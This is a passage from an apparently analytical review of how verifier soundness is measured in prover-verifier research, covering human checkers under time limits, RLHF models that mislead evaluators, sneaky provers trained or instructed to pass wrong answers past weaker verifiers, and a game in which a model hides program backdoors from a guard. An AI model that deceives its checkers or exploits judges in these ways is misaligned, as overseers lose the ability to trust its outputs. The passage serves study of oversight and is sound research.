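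Checkers may become less careful as they tire. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study with several rounds of judging, people relied on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. They reported an overwhelming cognitive load, and over time they became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". Most of the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong, so this change alone would lower measured accuracy.

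Some separate evidence suggests that the solutions did become subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of them, the average rating rose over the rounds while the rating of each solution's worst portion stayed very low, so the errors had apparently become more localised. This makes the fall in human accuracy more believable, but it doesn't show how many of those errors people missed. The pilot's accuracy figures also can't be compared with the main study's figures for the helpful prover, because the people and the time limit were different.

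### How a time limit can reverse a comparison

The 45-second limit is arbitrary for grade-school problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked GSM8K solutions with no time limit, and took 64.7 seconds on average when the solutions were in plain text. They also had to name the faulty step, which takes extra time, but a 45-second limit would probably have stopped many of them before they finished.

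A limit would do little harm to comparisons if it lowered accuracy equally for all solutions. But it hurts long solutions more than short ones. Suppose a solution takes *L* seconds to read, the limit is *T* seconds, and a reader who reaches an error notices it with probability *d*. Errors are equally likely to appear anywhere in the text. The reader accepts any solution in which they have found no error, and never rejects a correct one. On a balanced set, the reader's accuracy is then:

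> Accuracy = (1 + *d* × min(1, *T*/*L*)) / 2

A terse solution might take 40 seconds to read but skip steps, so that readers notice only 60% of the errors they reach. A detailed one might take 120 seconds, with readers noticing 90% of the errors they reach.

| Time limit | Terse solutions | Detailed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 80 seconds | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 120 seconds | 0.80 | 0.95 |

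Terse solutions are easier to check with a 45-second limit but harder to check with a two-minute limit, so each result applies to the time limit used.

The model trained only for correctness might be an example of this. When it was solving each problem in several ways, a reader with enough time could have checked one method against another. Its later, unintelligible solutions would probably have been hard to judge under any time limit. Kirchner and colleagues measured the loss of legibility at 45 seconds, so how much of it would remain at five minutes is unknown. Testing the same solutions at two or three time limits would show whether the ranking changes.

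Checkers can become more accurate without taking longer. Zhou and colleagues also showed the same reasoning in three interactive formats, with colour-coded quantities and either highlighted text, code-like lines or a diagram. Accuracy rose from 73.5% for plain text to 80.6% for highlighted text, 82.5% for code-like lines and 85.6% for the diagram. Average times fell slightly, to between 57.9 and 60.1 seconds, but no difference in time between any two formats was statistically significant.

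### Separating false acceptances from false rejections

A single accuracy figure for human checkers, like one for models, does not show whether they rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones. Contractors could reject more correct answers because the solutions are confusing, or accept more wrong answers because the solutions are persuasive. The plots of Kirchner and colleagues do not show which happened with the model trained only for correctness.

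Accuracy is a worse measure when the set of solutions is unbalanced. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The students evidently did more than reject everything, because they also identified the faulty step in 66.1% of cases with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. The diagram therefore probably helps people find errors, but with only one correct solution per person, the experiment provides little evidence about how often people reject correct solutions. Its significance tests also need to be read with care, because the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, presumably by mistake.

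Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that deals with both the mix of answers and the checker's own ability. A checker first judges the answer without any supporting reasoning. This divides the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether that first judgement was right. The score is the average accuracy over the four groups once the reasoning is visible:

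> Balanced verifiability = (accuracy on wrong answers first accepted + on wrong answers first rejected + on right answers first rejected + on right answers first accepted) / 4

Reasoning therefore has to correct bad first judgements and preserve good ones. The two judgements may come from different checkers or from one checker working in different ways.

In their human study, 19 undergraduates each judged answers to competition-level problems, eight with the model's reasoning and eight without it. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, too small to show that the reasoning did harm. But the result does show that people can be accurate without help from the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues had no condition in which contractors saw only the answer, and many adults can solve a grade-school problem in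 45 seconds. The contractors' accuracy therefore depends on their own arithmetic as well as the clarity of the solutions, although this matters less when comparing one prover with another.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report false acceptances separately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, usually using automatic estimates of their ratings. The researchers compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

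For the passages, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. For the programs, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output.

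| Task and source of reward in training | False acceptance rate, before and after | All errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, false acceptance rose by 23.5 points but the overall error rate rose by only 7.4. One likely reason is that people also accept more of a more persuasive model's correct answers, which offsets some of the added errors. The two columns also cover slightly different questions, because the researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong.

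The evaluators do not seem to have put less effort into checking the trained model's output. With the passages, they used the full three minutes for both models, so average time could not show any difference in difficulty. With the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. One evaluator was fully confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

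The cause of the increase is less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic rater never saw the passage. A model trained this way could learn to sound correct with little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, full passages and general chatbot preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the training no longer rewarded persuasion at the expense of correctness.

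They did not rerun the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The false acceptance rates therefore still measure how these people judged these outputs in three or ten minutes, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading to the same degree.

### Pay, skill and screening

Flat pay for completed work, as in the study of Kirchner and colleagues, gives contractors no financial reason to use all of their 45 seconds. Wen and colleagues paid for correct verdicts instead. For the passages, an evaluator earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for any other. For the programs, pay also depended on stated confidence:

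| Verdict on a program | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged evaluators from answering "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program works would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Claiming certainty always pays best. Wen and colleagues warn that the stated confidence levels are not real probabilities.

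The pay scheme can also affect the false acceptance rate. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so if evaluators guess to earn more when they would otherwise have chosen "unsure", some rejections become acceptances. The same scheme applied before and after training, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the rates themselves might be different under flat pay.

Measured accuracy also depends on the checkers' skill, which researchers partly control by deciding whose judgements to keep. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the passages and kept 35 after a trial with 10 examples each. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 out of 20, removing people who were careless or seemed to be submitting text from a chatbot. The false acceptance rates therefore describe fairly attentive checkers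 and would probably have been higher in a less selective study.

Kirchner and colleagues made their exclusions after collecting the data. If 71 contractors were right 80% of the time and the other four 50%, dropping the four would raise the average from 78.4% to 80%. This small change should affect all the provers similarly because every contractor judged a mix of them. Zhou and colleagues removed four of their 129 volunteers for averaging less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per question. A rule based on time selects less directly on accuracy, but it can still remove quick, capable checkers along with careless ones.

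### Expert refereeing without a short limit

Most of these choices are different when the checkers are experts with hours to spend on each solution. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and received 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each.

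The referees met for two days at Harvard in June 2026, and grading finished three days later. They wrote two or three reports on each of 39 solutions, which is between 78 and 117 reports in total, or about three or four per referee. The time limit therefore allowed hours for each solution. The referees received modest research funding and did not know which system had written which solution. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own verdicts.

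The referees' verdicts had four levels: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. When a proof contained an error or gap, the organisers asked referees to decide between minor and major revisions by whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review. A proof with a real gap can therefore pass if the repair is obvious, whereas the formal definition of soundness requires that no wrong solution passes. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

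The extra time mattered because referees often found that the systems worked through routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a citation that did not support the claim. Someone who skimmed such a proof would see mostly valid mathematics and could miss the errors. For one rejected solution to a probability problem, the reviews included an explicit counterexample to a lemma on which the proof depended. Extra time can also prevent referees from wrongly rejecting a proof. In a geometry proof, one referee marked a step as unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula found in some linear algebra textbooks.

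However, this process does not produce a false acceptance rate. Kirchner and colleagues could score their contractors against known numerical answers, but a research proof has no such key. The contributors' own solutions help, and a system that tries to prove a false statement is plainly wrong, but a valid proof may take a completely different route. The referees' verdicts therefore serve as the ground truth, and only the agreement between referees can be measured. On one solution in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another "minor revisions". They differed over exposition, and the solution passed either way. Agreement is some evidence that a verdict is right, but two experts can overlook the same gap.

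First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, accounted for referees' effort in its scoring. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial one received zero. Each solution had two or three referees and was scored from −1 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as correct.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and scored zero on each. A system gained nothing by withholding a doubtful proof under the earlier rules, but now it avoids a possible penalty and spares two or three experts the work of finding the error. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the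 pass rates of the two batches should not be pooled, because the scoring rule and the problems both changed.

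## How is soundness measured against a prover that tries to deceive?

A false acceptance rate measured on a prover's ordinary mistakes averages over the kinds of error that prover happens to make. Suppose 98% of its wrong solutions contain an arithmetic slip and 2% use a number from the wrong sentence. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 1% of the first kind and 90% of the second. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 2.8%. A prover that always took a number from the wrong sentence would get 90% of its wrong solutions past the same verifier.

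Soundness concerns the worst prover in the allowed family *H*, so the quantity to estimate is a maximum:

> Worst-case false acceptance rate = the highest share of wrong solutions that *v* accepts from any prover π′ in *H*

Researchers cannot compute this maximum for language models because they cannot try every prover, but they can build a deceptive prover and attack the verifier with it. Sampling error aside, the false acceptance rate under that attack is a lower bound on the maximum. A successful attack therefore proves the verifier unsound, but if the attack fails, a different one might still work. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost all the verifier error rates in their review were measured on fixed sets of outputs, and that such rates may understate how many exploitable errors a model would find during training.

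### Attacks on a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier may look robust in training without checking the proof at all. It can achieve high accuracy by recognising a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to go with wrong answers, but it will fail as soon as the prover's wrong answers no longer have that feature.

They therefore stopped training the verifier and gave the attacker more resources. In one attack, they trained the prover for another 500 steps. In the other, they bypassed the prover and directly adjusted the numbers in each message to raise the verifier's acceptance score. Direct adjustment requires access to the verifier's internals, but it can find messages that the prover would never have sent.

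They ran both attacks on the coloured-plus task and on a simpler one. In the simpler task, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends one of 16 symbols, and the verifier has to name the digit from the symbol alone. The prover always tries to make the verifier answer 1. One of the symbols is available only when the digit is 1, so sending it proves the answer is 1.

Verifiers trained in the game rejected every false claim in three of the four tests and about 99% in the fourth, where the researchers optimised messages directly on the plus task. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures as precision, but a verifier that accepts all true claims cannot have a precision of zero. They are presumably the share of false claims rejected, which is what the captions call them.)

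The contrast between the two kinds of training is convincing, but the near-perfect scores partly reflect selection. On the simpler task, training continued until the frozen verifier's scores were perfect. On the plus task, robustness fluctuated during training, and the paper reports the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The results show that this training can produce a robust verifier, but not how often it does. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

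### Counting the steps to an exploit

Kirchner and colleagues also found tells in language models' solutions. After the first round of training, a very small classifier could distinguish the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's almost perfectly, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance. A verifier from an early round may therefore have learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style.

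The sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to find convincing wrong solutions. This suggests that the verifier was becoming more robust, but the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful prover, which alone could have slowed it down. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained separate provers with only the sneaky role against the verifiers from five rounds.

They used three rewards for these attackers. The relative reward is the one from the main training runs, which subtracts the average score of a batch. The gated reward pays the verifier's raw score for a wrong solution and a penalty of −2 for a correct one. The score-only reward pays the raw score whether or not the solution is correct. For example, if the batch average is 0.5, the attacker would earn:

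| Solution | Relative reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, scores 1.3 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Wrong, scores 0.2 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Correct, scores 1.3 | −0.8 | −2 | +1.3 |

An attack with the relative or gated reward counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. The score-only attack does not reward wrong answers as such, so if the verifier were sound, the prover would score best by solving the problem. That attack therefore counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which meant the prover had found wrong answers that the verifier scored higher than correct ones.

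Each test measures how many training steps an attack needs to succeed. This number generally rose from round to round, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit, although verifier size also affects the training game itself. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, the relative and score-only attacks continued to find exploits until round 4, the last round tested. The paper gives the other step counts only in plots.

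Counting the steps a prover needs to find an exploit measures how much effort deception takes, and makes it possible to compare verifiers without choosing a cut-off. But if the prover finds no exploit within 8,000 steps, the true number could be anything higher, such as 9,000 or a million.

The definition of success can also hide partial failures. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions all score about 1, while a quarter of the attacker's wrong solutions score 2 and the rest score −1. The wrong solutions average −0.25, so the attack counts as a failure, but any cut-off low enough to accept the correct solutions would also accept a quarter of the wrong ones. A step count therefore can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

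Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi trained models against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and in 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds, training collapsed because the model had found a way to exploit the judge. If an attack works half the time, one failed run is weak evidence that the verifier is sound, whereas five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues do not report repeated runs of each attack, so some differences between neighbouring rounds could be due to chance.

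Resistance to one attack also does not always carry over to another. In a variant of the game, the provers trained on the score-only reward throughout, and some verifiers became fully resistant to score-only attacks of up to 8,000 steps. When the researchers attacked verifiers from this variant using the other two rewards, robustness had improved in only some cases.

Kirchner and colleagues call their three attacks "far from complete". All start from the same kind of model and include a small penalty for drifting from it, so they mostly explore text close to what the model would already write. A fuller test would add white-box attacks, which use the verifier's weights, as Anil and colleagues did. These are harder with language models because text is made of discrete tokens, which an attacker can't adjust by small amounts. Simpler attacks may be enough, since trivial inputs can fool some model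 judges.

### Letting the verifier pick its favourite

Searching many solutions can also expose a verifier's weaknesses, without training an attacker. In what Kirchner and colleagues call balanced best-of-*n*, the verifier scores *n* solutions to each problem, half of them correct and half incorrect. The result is the share of problems on which the verifier scores a correct solution highest. A verifier that guesses gets 50% for any *n*.

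For *n* = 2, this is the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one to the same problem. It resembles the area under the ROC curve, but a verifier can't improve it by recognising hard problems. As *n* grows, the test becomes more sensitive to rare failures. Suppose one wrong solution in 100 scores higher than every correct one, and the rest score lower than every correct one. The verifier then picks a correct solution with probability 0.99^(*n*/2), which is the chance that none of the *n*/2 wrong solutions is one of the high-scoring ones.

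| Solutions to choose from | Chance that the favourite is correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 200 | 37% |

A verifier that does very well in pairwise comparisons can still be poor at picking the best of hundreds of solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, which says that the accuracy a system can reach with an imperfect verifier depends on the ROC curve near zero false acceptances, and that tests using little computation cannot predict that accuracy.

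Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from each round's helpful prover and had that round's verifier choose among them. The verifier chose correct solutions more often in later rounds. The samples were balanced between correct and incorrect solutions, so the rise cannot be explained by later provers giving the verifier fewer wrong ones. However, the prover and the verifier both changed between rounds, so part of the improvement may come from clearer solutions rather than a better verifier.

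The test also leaves out the easiest and hardest problems. With *n* = 200, a problem counts only if the sample contains at least 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, which excludes problems that the prover solves more than about 96% or less than about 4% of the time. Another limitation is that the wrong solutions are the helpful prover's own mistakes. Selection finds the most persuasive of these, but a prover trained to deceive might write more persuasive ones.

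### Flaws that become more localised

The attacks that still get past the verifier also change. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, the average of GPT-4's ratings of the sneaky solutions rose while the minimum stayed low, which suggests that the flaws became more localised. For example, suppose a solution has ten portions, each rated 1 if valid and 0 if not. The average is 0.5 with five invalid portions and 0.9 with one, but the minimum is 0 in both cases.

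Two of the paper's samples show the difference. In one from round 0, John takes three exams in three hours. The first exam takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, and the question is how long the third took. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, and the correct answer is 45 minutes.

In a sample from round 3, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875 when dividing 1,150 by 400. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step follows correctly from the one before.

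A single flaw is much easier to miss than several. If a checker notices each flaw independently with 50% probability, a solution with five flaws passes about 3% of the time, and a solution with one flaw passes half the time. But the trend holds only on average. Another sample from round 3 contains the claim that November has 11 days.

The low minimum ratings also mean that GPT-4 could usually detect the flaw. The late sneaky solutions are good at deceiving a small verifier, but a larger one might still catch them. Whether attacks succeed therefore depends on the particular verifier as well as the particular attacker.

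### Repeated runs without a new attacker

Hammond and Adam-Day estimated worst-case error by repeating their tests. They tested several protocols in which a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, questions one or two stronger GPT-4o provers about whether a program meets its specification. They used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct human solution and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median edit was seven characters long.

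Formally, the worst-case loss is the verifier's highest probability of error on any single input. One program that the verifier always gets wrong makes this loss 1, so the measure would probably not distinguish between verifiers in practice. Hammond and Adam-Day instead tested the verifier 10 times on each program and reported the share of programs it got wrong every time.

Most protocols did better on this measure than a verifier working alone. The best used two provers that could not communicate with each other, so that the verifier could cross-examine them. The researchers also tried a version of the training in which the true label replaced some of the verifier's verdicts. This reduced the share of always-wrong programs for every protocol but had a small and mixed effect on average accuracy, which suggests that average accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the worst cases directly.

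Still, the measure is loose. If the verifier errs on a program with probability *e* in each run, it is wrong all 10 times with probability *e*¹⁰.

| Chance of error in each run | Chance of being wrong 10 times out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The measure counts programs on which the verifier is always wrong, so it almost never includes a program that fools the verifier half the time, even though a prover that could try twice would usually succeed. A verifier that tossed a coin would be always wrong on only about 0.1% of programs and would look nearly perfect. After training, the verifier working alone was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given program, while its verdicts varied more in most of the dialogues. Some of the improvement measured for the protocols with dialogue may therefore come from inconsistency. The measure also includes correct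 programs that the verifier always rejects, which are failures of completeness.

The researchers used the provers from training and did not train new ones against the final verifier. These provers also could not choose the flaw, because the bugs were already in the programs. In the theoretical part of the paper, the researchers add an adversary that picks the inputs on which the verifier does worst, and prove that this leaves the game's approximate equilibria essentially unchanged. They did not use this adversary in the experiments.

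The theory also gives conditions under which training for low average error is enough to keep worst-case error low. One is that the verifier's probability of error changes only gradually between similar inputs, so inputs missing from a large sample have error probabilities close to those of similar inputs in it. Code is unlikely to meet this condition, since changing a few characters can make a correct program faulty. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

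### Telling a model to defend a wrong answer

The simplest way to get a deceptive prover is to ask a model to deceive. Zhang and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used the dialogue format from *Trust but Verify*, in which the prover gives an answer with supporting claims and the verifier accepts it, rejects it or challenges the weakest point. They allowed up to 12 rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier.

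The prover was given the correct answer and told to defend a wrong one. Knowing the answer makes deception easier, since a prover that has to work it out may argue for the correct answer by accident. Kim and Lee gave their sneaky translator the true answer for the same reason. In the naive version, the prover chose a plausible wrong option and argued for it. In the strategic version, the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to maintain a convincing defence. The verifier did not know about either arrangement.

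| Prover | Wrong answers accepted | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12 of 198 | 6.1% | 3.5% to 10.3% |
| Strategic | 18 of 198 | 9.1% | 5.8% to 13.9% |

Four runs ended because the prover's output was unreadable, and these count as rejections. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.307 in an exact test that compares the outcomes question by question).

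With totals of 12 and 18, that *p*-value is possible only if just the naive prover fooled the verifier on 9 questions, just the strategic prover on 15, and both on 3. At least one prover therefore fooled it on 27 of the 198 questions, or 13.6%. This combined rate is closer to a measure of soundness than either prover's rate alone, because soundness depends on whether any prover can win on each question. The combined rate would probably rise further with a third strategy, or even with a second run of the same two.

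Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of the wrong answers in either test with a deceptive prover. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, its first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers unchanged (14.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 28%. It may be higher for honest mistakes because they happen mostly on questions that are hard for the prover, which are probably hard for the verifier too. The deceptive provers had to defend wrong answers to all 198 questions, including easy ones that the verifier may have been able to answer correctly itself. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive provers on the same 47 questions.

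Zhang and colleagues do not treat 6.1% or 9.1% as a bound on false acceptance. Their theory requires a limit on how often a check can pass any given false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. The stress tests cover only two strategies and average the results over questions. The average could be 6% even if a prover could fool the verifier every time on a few questions and never on the rest. The proven bounds also require checks with a known chance of exposing an error, but in these tests the verifier chose its own challenges.

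The methods differ most in how much freedom they give the attacker:

| Test | How the prover adapts to the verifier | Who chooses the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Further training, or direct optimisation of messages | The attacker | Share of false claims rejected |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 8,000 steps of new training | The attacker | Steps before success |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Only through the earlier joint training | The model that inserted the bugs | Share of programs always misjudged in 10 runs |
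| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions and dialogue, without training | The attacker | Share of wrong answers accepted |

Kirchner and colleagues test a language-model verifier the hardest, but their tests do not yield a false acceptance rate. The stress tests by Zhang and colleagues yield one, but they use a much weaker attacker. It would be more informative to combine the two approaches by training new provers that know the correct answers against a frozen verifier, then reporting how many wrong solutions it accepts at the cut-off used in practice.

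### How much a failed attack rules out

Even a perfect result in such a test would leave some room for error. Suppose the verifier had rejected all 198 wrong answers. If the true false acceptance rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is (1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

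> (1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/198) ≈ 0.015

A true rate of about 1.5% is therefore still possible. When no run fails, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

A success rate of 1.5% per attempt may be too high if the prover can try again. With 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, but retries still help. Gupta and Joshi report an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks with tests as the verifier. The attacker got an incorrect repair past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep revising.

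The 1.5% limit applies only to the tested prover, on questions like those in the test. More runs would reduce the sampling error for that prover but would provide no information about one with a different strategy, more training or access to the verifier's weights. Such a prover's false acceptance rate could be anything up to 100%.

A failed attack is therefore best understood as evidence of how much effort it takes to fool the verifier. If three kinds of attacker each train for 8,000 steps without success, someone who wants to fool it will probably need more computation or a better idea. This estimate helps when comparing two verifiers or judging whether an attack would be worth the effort, but it holds only until someone finds an easier attack.

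## How does the capability gap between prover and verifier affect the scores?

An acceptance rate depends on both the prover and the verifier. A verifier that catches most of a weak prover's mistakes may miss most of a strong one's. Kirchner and colleagues found that attackers needed more training to fool larger verifiers. To study this effect, researchers have measured how much stronger the prover is using the ratio of the two models' training compute, the difference in how often they solve the same problems, and skill ratings like those used in chess.

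### Three measures of the gap

Kirchner and colleagues define the gap as the ratio between the prover's and the verifier's pretraining compute. Experimenters can choose this ratio in advance, without test problems or an answer key. But capability also depends on the quality of the training data, later training and how long a model reasons before it answers. The ratio leaves these out, so it means little for models from different developers. It also doesn't apply to human verifiers, and it ignores the difficulty of the task. Two models a thousandfold apart in compute might both solve nearly every grade-school problem and fail nearly every research problem.

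Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measure the gap by comparing solving rates. They sample 64 solutions per problem from each model and calculate the share that reach the right answer. If the prover solves 80% of a set of problems and the verifier 50%, the gap is 30 points. This measures capability on the problems in question, but it requires known answers and may not carry over to other problems. It also shows little difference between models when the problems are easy for both, even though a model that can solve a problem may still miss the flaw in someone else's solution. On the easiest maths problems in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

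Skill ratings measure success against an opponent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which plays the verifier's part, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They use the Elo system from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

> Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

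When the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the Houdini is rated 200 points higher, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points higher. Each model gets separate Guard and Houdini ratings in every game, because it may be better at one role than the other.

Engels and colleagues compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. They expected the game rating to stay flat for models too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once play can't improve. They tested this by having models write programs to play a counting game, in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings followed the expected shape and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy, which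 is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16.

Some weaker models did not fit the curve, possibly because Arena votes reflect what people like as well as what models can do. Game ratings record only who won. In one of the games, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and wins if the backdoor works and the Guard fails to flag it. A Guard that flagged every program would never lose, so the rating does not measure how often a Guard accepts sound programs.

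### Training against smaller and larger verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues repeated their training game with verifiers of several sizes. Training went much the same way when the verifier's compute was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's (10^−3 to 10^−1.8), but it broke down with the smallest and largest verifiers tested.

When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One sample solution is for the question about the age of Shawna's father, where the correct answer is 45. It opens with a string of near-identical sentences about defining "useful concepts", gives 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, adds 300 and 190 to get 385, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at maths, but its solutions were again hard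 to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, in which case the prover presumably learns little from its scores. They also suspect that when the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and exploit them.

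They also acknowledge that poor settings may be to blame. The main setting they tuned was the share of the verifier's training data that came from each earlier round. They tuned it for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same value for the other sizes, so better settings might have prevented the failures at the extremes of verifier size.

The runs that used the score-only reward throughout make tuning a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The researchers again tuned the data mixture for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, but verifiers three to ten times larger gained the most robustness. Smaller verifiers and the one as large as the prover gained less, so a middle range of sizes did best even though the tuning favoured a smaller one. The exact limits of that range probably depend on the models and the task.

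Separating the verifier's skill as a judge from its effect on what the prover learns to write requires models that stay fixed.

### Correct answers to harder problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 15 fixed models, each as both prover and verifier. These were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning about text. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average solving rate. For each prover and problem, the verifiers judged eight solutions, four correct and four incorrect where possible. The verifiers reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and never saw the right answer.

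As problems became easier, verifiers' true acceptance rate, the share of correct answers they accepted, rose across model families and subjects. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

A likely reason is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, their own answers are more often wrong, so they reject correct solutions that disagree with them. To test this, GPT-4.1-mini checked GPT-4o's written verdicts for solving mistakes. On hard problems, it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. Some of these mistakes may be a result of the rejection, because a verifier often has to assert something false to justify rejecting a correct solution.

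The same habit can push a verifier below chance. Suppose a verifier ignores the solution, solves a multiple-choice problem with *m* options itself, and accepts only matching answers. If it is right with probability *s*, its true acceptance rate is *s*. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, its false acceptance rate is (1 − *s*)/(*m* − 1), and Youden's index is:

> *J* = (*ms* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

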